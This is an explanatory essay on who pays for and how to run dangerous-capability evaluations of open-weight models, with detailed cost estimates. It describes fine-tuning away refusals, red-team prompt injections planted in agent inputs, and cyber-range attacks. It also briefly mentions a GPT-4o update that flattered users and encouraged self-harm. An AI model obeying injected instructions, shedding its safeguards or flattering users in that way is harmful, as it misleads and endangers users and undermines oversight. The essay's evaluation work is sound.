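# Who pays to evaluate open-weight AI models when evaluation becomes expensive

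## What it means to evaluate an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and, with enough computing hardware, run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns its input into useful output. The large language model Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the news site TechInformed.

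A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers use it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The main developers of open-weight models are Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. OpenAI has also published some open-weight models, called gpt-oss.

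Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, points out that most such releases leave out the training data and code. Licences can add further limits. Moonshot's lets anyone use, modify and pass on Kimi K3, but requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the company.

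Many developers both sell access to a model and give away its weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until the weights were released, the model was effectively closed, and Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn it. Giving the weights away can make commercial sense. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that letting other organisations host the model could spread it well beyond Moonshot's own machines.

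Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Companies usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who download the weights pay the developer nothing per token, but they have to own or rent the hardware.

### What changes when the weights are public

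In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it cannot change or remove the copies on other people's machines. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

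Release also removes most safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Some are part of the service that hosts the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to ban a user. These no longer apply when somebody runs the model privately. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. These refusals remain in the released weights, but they are easy to undo by fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists retraining on harmful examples as a known way to do this, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the refusals by accident.

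A modified copy can circulate in any country, just as the original can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

Open weights also have benefits. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, and can build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. Researchers can study its internals, which some safety work requires, and outsiders can test it without asking permission. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that argument. The argument seems right, but it weakens if a hosting company serves a modified copy to anyone who pays.

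It makes sense to test a closed model as customers use it, with its safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, the evaluator also has to estimate what the model could do after someone removes the safeguards, and a refusal during testing is weak evidence about that.

### The main kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example in cyberattacks, in biology or by operating on its own. Evaluation methods differ greatly in the effort they require. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the range. It is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, while it reached the closed models in the comparison through their APIs.

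The simplest method is the question set, a fixed list of questions with known answers. CAISI used one called GPQA Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts get right and most other people get wrong. GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% correctly. Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, which is far more capable at cyberattacks, scored 92.9%, so the test barely distinguishes the two.

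Agent tasks separate the models much better. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Its scaffold is the software around the model that provides those tools, along with memory and instructions. ExploitBench, an agent benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, plus the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws, and the score is the share of attack milestones reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

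A cyber range is larger still. It is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the range ten times. The model reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. Nobody defends it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders deliberately included a path for the attack.

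In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. CAISI planted hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent was handling, to see whether the instructions could take control of the agent. None of the 31 published attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

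Uplift studies compare how well participants do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. They come closest to measuring what most people care about, which is how much the model would help someone who wants to do harm.

All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to perform as well as it can. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and on The Last Ones it is 100 million tokens. A model that fails at that limit may lack the skill, or it may have needed more tokens or a better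 scaffold, and finding out which costs money. Testing has been getting more expensive as the tasks get longer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

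Lags of this kind grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag also depends on the measure used. In October, Willison quoted a different Artificial Analysis score that put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. In May, the research group Epoch AI used its own index to put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about three months for October 2025. On this evidence, the gap has stayed within a few months for at least a year, though Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

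The usual estimate of how far open-weight models lag is larger for cyberattack, at six to seven months. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models in October 2026 on a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models with 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the three-month and six-to-seven-month figures describe different models at different dates. I would not treat the difference between them as a reliable measure of how much further behind open models are on cyber.

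Government testers found the opposite order in an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. By CAISI's measurements, it matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability, so the cyber gap was smaller. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model four months behind on short tests of single skills and almost seven months behind on cyber ranges, though the institute trusts the range results less because it has fewer ranges. The institute had previously measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

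Developers tend to report more favorable comparisons for their models than independent evaluators do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no model could have seen the problems in training.

UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind them but could already take over a small, weakly defended network once in ten tries.

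### Who does the testing

A company that sells a closed model usually tests it, because the company runs the service and has to deal with what goes wrong there. An open-weight model's developer, a government or a nonprofit may test it, or it may go untested, and it is often unclear who should pay for the tests.

Some developers test their own models extensively. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned versions of it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another approach, used for a fully open multilingual model from Switzerland. The developers make a copy of each release candidate with the refusals removed, test that copy, and also give outside evaluators access to it. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security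 or safeguards. It may have run such tests privately, but outsiders cannot use unpublished results.

Governments filled part of that gap. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the weights came out, too late to affect the release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It was narrower, since the two bodies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

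Nonprofits usually evaluate open-weight models after release. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

No rule guarantees any of this for the next model. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of leading open-weight models and found that most contained no test of what the model could do after tampering.

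## Working out what an evaluation costs

An evaluator can estimate the price of testing a model from five numbers that multiply together and four costs that come on top:

> cost = (conditions × tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token) + grading + hardware + staff + human participants

A condition is one combination of model, scaffold, instructions and safeguards. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model as released, and again with its refusals removed, has two conditions. Repeats are separate attempts at the same task. Evaluators need them because a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

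*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models on 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of 23,880 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. If every attempt had used its full budget, the experiment would have used about 329 billion tokens. The actual total was lower because many attempts ended early, when the model solved the task or kept repeating the same answer.

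An agent's average price per token is hard to read off a price list because it depends on how much of the text is cached. The agent's scaffold usually sends the transcript so far back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached tokens. With a hypothetical mix of 95% cached tokens, 4% new input and 1% output, the average is $1.10 per million, compared with $8.32 without the cache. Real bills are also low. UK AISI puts a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or $0.85 per million.

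Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the result, as in a hacking exercise where the model has to find a hidden string. It costs more when another model or a specialist has to read the answers. Hardware costs cover the machines that run the model, if the evaluator hosts it, and any machines the tasks need. Staff build the tasks, keep the runs going and check the transcripts for errors and cheating. Evaluators also need human participants when they measure how long people take to do a task or how much a model helps them.

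### What published evaluations have cost

Even short questions were expensive to run at scale in 2022. That year Stanford researchers released HELM, which tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the API fees at $85 to $10,926 per model. Open models took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). The whole evaluation cost roughly $100,000.

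Agents make each task longer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 per attempt, but costs varied widely. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

Much of the spread in cost comes from the scaffold. In a $22,000 comparison, Exgentic found that some agent setups cost 33 times as much as others on identical tasks. The expensive setups are not reliably better. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right. An evaluator who wants to find a model's best performance therefore can't rely on the most expensive scaffold and may have to test several, each of which adds to the cost.

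One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Most of that is for the agent's own work, at about $400 in API fees per paper, or $8,000 in total. A second, cheaper model then grades the results against thousands of criteria for $66 per paper, or $1,320. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, more than the agent's work. OpenAI also built a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200, because many groups could not afford the full one.

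Some tasks need their own hardware. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours on one graphics processor for each. That makes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. This cost is on top of the agent's tokens and does not fall when token prices do.

Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one agent's PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% if it must succeed on all eight attempts at a task. Customers care about that consistency, but an attacker who can keep retrying may need only one success, so dangerous-capability evaluations use repeats mainly to catch successes that a single attempt would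 miss.

### What people cost

Benchmark prices usually leave out human work, including the work of setting a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, had both people and agents attempt a suite of 170 tasks and recorded how long the people took. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, includes 71 attempts by human experts, with a limit of eight hours on each problem.

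Expert time is expensive. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, puts an experienced cybersecurity professional in Britain at $125 to $190 an hour, though this is only one commentator's figure. At that rate, 71 eight-hour attempts by experts would cost $71,000 to $108,000, whereas the hardware for one pass of an agent through RE-Bench costs $140 to $840. One expert spending 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,500 to $3,800. Evaluators pay for a human baseline once per set of tasks and can reuse it for later models.

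Uplift studies are harder to reuse, because each new model may help people in a different way. Their cost grows with the number of participants, the hours each one spends and the number of groups in the comparison. Paying the participants in a hypothetical study with two groups of 50 people, each working 20 hours at $50 an hour, would cost $100,000. If the task is biological laboratory work, the organisers also need bench space, materials, trained supervisors and safety approval.

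### How large the token budget has to be

The number of tokens per attempt strongly affects both the price and the result. UK AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* gives the fullest evidence for cyberattack. The institute gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual and recorded how their scores rose as they used more tokens. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, which each test a specific skill, took a model at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

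UK AISI also estimated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the horizon grew about 60% more steeply at the larger budget, so an evaluator who keeps to the smaller one will underestimate the newest models most.

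The gains become expensive well before they stop. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The last doubling, from 25 to 50 million, would cost as much as the first 25 million tokens and raise the success rate from about 25% to 30%.

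The runs cost less than their token limits suggest. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. Both organisations attribute the expense to the number of tasks and repeats.

Larger token budgets raise scores on some benchmarks but barely change them on others. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about 12 points on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when they raised the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million, though the gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens, going to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added 0.3 points. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most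 where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. This fits the results, and it means cyber evaluations are among the worst places to cut the token budget.

Time limits have a similar effect. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether models can break encryption algorithms, the evaluators gave Claude Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. It broke 75 algorithms in the harder part of the benchmark, up from 61. The extra hours mostly let the model build and run attacks it could already devise, and many of the remaining tasks were beyond any practical budget.

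A cheap test with a small token budget may be enough to show how a new open-weight model compares with others. When UK AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on its narrow cyber tasks, it used 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with 50 million, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. However, a test with the smaller budget may miss the hardest attack a model can carry out.

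### Predicting the budget from the task

UK AISI offers a way to estimate the tokens a task needs from the time it takes a person. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded and compared them with the human time. The relationship was roughly a power law:

> tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

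A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

The institute illustrates this with examples that rise much faster than the formula allows: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the formula gives at most 60 times as many tokens. The examples imply about 1,000 times as many, which would need an exponent of about 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour working week would need an exponent of about 1.9.

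The Last Ones fits the formula better. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, a 20-hour task should need 20 million with an exponent of 1.0 and nearly 300 million with an exponent of 1.9. The observed minimum is 30 million, not far from the first figure. MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, looks more like the examples. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take an engineer weeks.

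The fitted exponent also describes the cheapest success by any agent, so an evaluator should plan for a larger budget than it implies. Increasing the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the 80% time horizon only 7-fold, giving an exponent of about 1.5 for reliable success. UK AISI lists the analysis behind its exponent as forthcoming. Until it appears, a budget based on the exponent is best treated as a minimum, and the rounded examples are too imprecise for estimating costs.

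A safer method is to check whether the score is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain over the last doubling of the token budget into a rate per tenfold increase, and treat anything below one percentage point as levelling off. By that standard, all ten models they examined on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million, so their scores at those budgets are lower limits.

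*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period of model releases it covers, so budgets do not have to grow indefinitely. That number has grown over time, however, and a budget that was ample for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

### A worked price

Ten attempts at a cyber range, at 100 million tokens each, use a billion tokens. At $0.50 to $5 per million, that costs $500 to $5,000. UK AISI's figures mostly fall near the low end of that estimate. At advertised prices, ten such attempts would cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6, $460 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute used other hosting companies for the two open-weight models, so its bills may have differed.

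Ten attempts may not be enough. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 straight failures, which would cost about $2,700 to $5,000 at $46 to $85 per run. UK AISI itself has saved money by doing fewer long runs. In its April comparison on The Last Ones, it gave some older models 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million.

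A full cyber evaluation also includes the shorter tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes one with 107 tasks, five runs of each and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. That allows up to 26.75 billion tokens for one model in one condition. At UK AISI's average of $10 per run, the 535 runs would cost about $5,350.

The table prices a modest evaluation of one open-weight model in three conditions: as released, with refusals removed, and with a second scaffold. It assumes that two specialists work for four weeks at Bowley's rates.

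| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | 3 conditions × 10 attempts × 100 million tokens, at $0.50–5 per million | $1,500–15,000 |
| Short cyber tasks | 3 conditions × 107 tasks × 5 attempts, at $10 per attempt | $16,050 |
| Staff | 2 people × 160 hours, at $125–190 an hour | $40,000–60,800 |
| Total | | about $58,000–92,000 |

Staff account for roughly two thirds of the total. Four weeks is a guess, and a team with everything already set up might need much less. The estimate also assumes that the tasks exist and that somebody else hosts the model at an ordinary price per token. It leaves out biology, human participants, and the fine-tuning that a determined attacker might do.

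### What gets cheaper and what does not

Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that falling prices do not solve the problem of expensive evaluations. In a talk in May 2025, he said that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. But models also do better when people spend more on running them, so finding out what the newest ones can do takes a large budget. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation would cost millions of dollars per year. If nobody pays, society learns what a new model can do only once the ability has become cheap and widespread. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them at that point.

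Later research supports the direction of both trends but finds that prices fell more slowly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Their estimate is lower than Cottier's partly because they priced the whole benchmark, and newer models tend to use more tokens. For SWE-bench Verified, they had too little data to be sure the price fell at all.

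That estimate covers models that offered the best score for their price. A customer can switch to one of those, but an evaluator has to test whichever model has just come out. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, fell by a factor of only about 1.2 per year, and the margin of error was wide enough that the price may have risen.

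Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can occur together: if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the total cost rises tenfold. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, while savings in tokens were smaller and less even.

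A cyber range can be cheap to solve once a model is capable enough. Zero Energy is UK AISI's hardest range and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and its median time was 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours, so the cost fell 61% from one model to the next. Twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000, which any government or large developer can afford.

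A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A failed run therefore proves much less than a successful one, which shows that the ability exists. It is also more expensive, because it uses its whole budget instead of ending as soon as the model gets in. Evaluators will often have to rely on failed runs for an open-weight model that trails the leaders, because they will often be trying to show that it cannot do something.

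Falling token prices also don't reduce the cost of building the test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At Bowley's rates, each person working on it full time would have cost $100,000 to $150,000. UK AISI expected the range to stay difficult for longer, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. When closed models solve a test that quickly, its builders have to start on the next one sooner.

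This is less of a problem for open-weight models because they arrive later. A cyber range that the best closed models have already solved can still measure an open model that is months behind, and a government that built the range for closed models has already paid for it. For cyber tests of this kind, I expect token costs to keep shrinking relative to the cost of the staff who run the test and interpret the results. Human baselines and uplift studies don't get cheaper in these ways, because their cost depends on wages and the number of participants.

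## Adding the tests that open weights require

An evaluator of an open-weight model often has to add the cost of hosting and fine-tuning to the estimate of $58,000 to $92,000, because a test of the released version gives only a lower bound on what users can get the model to do. Users can remove its refusals, train it further on the task they care about, or give it better tools.

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared the version meant for the public with a copy it had trained for biology. On questions about biological threats that call for long written answers, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what the model knew. The trained copy scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

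To get a better estimate, an evaluator adds these steps to an ordinary evaluation:

1. Download the weights and run them on hardware the evaluator controls.
2. Check that this setup reproduces scores the developer has published.
3. Test the model without the filters and monitoring that a hosting service would add.
4. Test it again after worst-case fine-tuning, which is further training by the evaluator to estimate what a malicious user could make of the model.
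5. Test it with better tools and scaffolds than the developer supplied.
6. After release, test the most important modified versions that other people publish.

### Hosting a model of about three trillion parameters

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but running the model takes a lot of memory. The files total 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of the 2.8 trillion parameters in about four bits each, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but all 2.8 trillion must be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

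A standard machine holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. Kimi K3 barely fits, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models. They give a minimum of 16 chips for the B200, which has less memory. Runpod, which rents out such machines, considers eight B300s suitable for evaluation and light use. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for companies with many customers, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

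EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that in late November 2026 a B300 cost $10.85 an hour to rent and a B200 $9.52. Thunder Compute (2026) found that October list prices for the B300 ranged from $7.10 at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud service.

| Hardware for Kimi K3 | Price per chip-hour | Total per hour | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
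| 8 B300, Modal's list price | $7.10 | $57 | $9,500 |
| 8 B300, late-November estimate | $10.85 | $87 | $14,600 |
| 8 B300, Amazon's list price | $17.80 | $142 | $23,900 |
| 16 B200, late-November estimate | $9.52 | $152 | $25,600 |
| 32 H100, interruptible | $2.00 | $64 | $10,800 |

The last row is Hyperstack's own run on older chips. The low price is for spare machines that Hyperstack can take back at any time, so a day-long agent run could end early. According to Hyperstack's log, the server could hold only about 140,000 tokens at once across all requests, although its advertised limit was a million, so a long attempt might not fit.

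The format of the weights can matter as much as the number of parameters. A model with three trillion parameters at eight bits each would take up at least 3 terabytes, so it would need two of the eight-chip B300 machines, at about $174 an hour.

Renting eight B300s around the clock for the four weeks in the earlier estimate would cost about $58,000 at the late-November price. That would replace the $18,000 to $31,000 the evaluator would have paid a hosting company for tokens and raise the total to between $98,000 and $119,000. An evaluator who rents the machine only during tests would pay less.

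A rented machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so running one attempt at a time is wasteful. On 16 GB300 chips, close relatives of the B300, vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user, or 370 with a small model drafting text for the large one to check. If the model generates 1% of the tokens in a 100-million-token cyber-range attempt and takes in the rest as input, generation alone would take 2.4 hours at the slower speed and 45 minutes at the faster one. At the B300 price, that would cost about $410 or $130, compared with $46 to $85 for an attempt at the advertised prices of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Running more attempts at once lowers the cost of each, until the machine runs out of memory for them.

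GPU rental prices have also been rising while the price of a given level of model ability falls. The cloud company Nebius charged about $6.10 an hour for a B300 GPU before May 2026 and $9.50 from October, a 56% increase, according to 赵's article *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* on a Chinese financial news site.

### Making sure the model runs properly

A setup mistake can lower a model's scores and lead the evaluator to conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. Kimi K3's setup allowed many such mistakes. Its prompts have to follow an exact format, which Moonshot produces with a special program instead of the usual text template. The serving software also has to separate the model's reasoning from its answers and tool requests. On release day, vLLM could run Kimi K3 only from a ready-made package, because it depended on unreleased versions of other software.

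CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a good example of how to handle this. It ran the FP8 version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. FP8 stores each parameter in eight bits instead of sixteen, which halves the memory the model takes up. CAISI rented H200, B200 and B300 chips and used Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, to rule out setup errors and confirm that the smaller format did not significantly reduce performance.

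Both of those benchmarks consist of separate questions, so matching the developer's scores on them is only weak evidence that the model can use its tools properly throughout a long agent run. Repeating one of the developer's agent benchmarks would be a better check but would cost more.

CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's API or other companies' copies, and it warns that doing so may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A hosting company might, for example, add its own filters or use a more compressed version. An evaluator who uses a hosting company to save money should therefore try to reproduce the developer's scores.

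### Deciding how far to go with fine-tuning

An evaluator that runs the weights privately can test without a hosting service's filters at no extra cost, but removing the model's own refusals takes further work. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so it describes its results on the model's safeguards as a lower bound. The refusals probably had little effect on the model's cyber scores, since it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI checked. In biology, refusals can hide almost all of a model's capability, as they did with gpt-oss.

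How much fine-tuning to pay for depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) recommends describing the attacker before the tests begin, much as medical researchers write down their planned analysis before a trial. The description covers the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the evaluator imagined a weak attacker.

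Assuming an unskilled attacker makes the test cheap, but the assumption is only safe if nobody more skilled is likely to share their work. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was the first large example of this kind of testing. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend at least $1 million on computing, but lacked the means to build a similar model from scratch. At the late-November price, $1 million would rent 64 B300s for two months. OpenAI may have spent a different amount on its own tests.

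OpenAI trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattack. It used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and makes successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained the biology version with access to a web browser and the cyber version on 264 hacking exercises. It also tracks the risk that AI systems will improve themselves, but left that risk out of these tests because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

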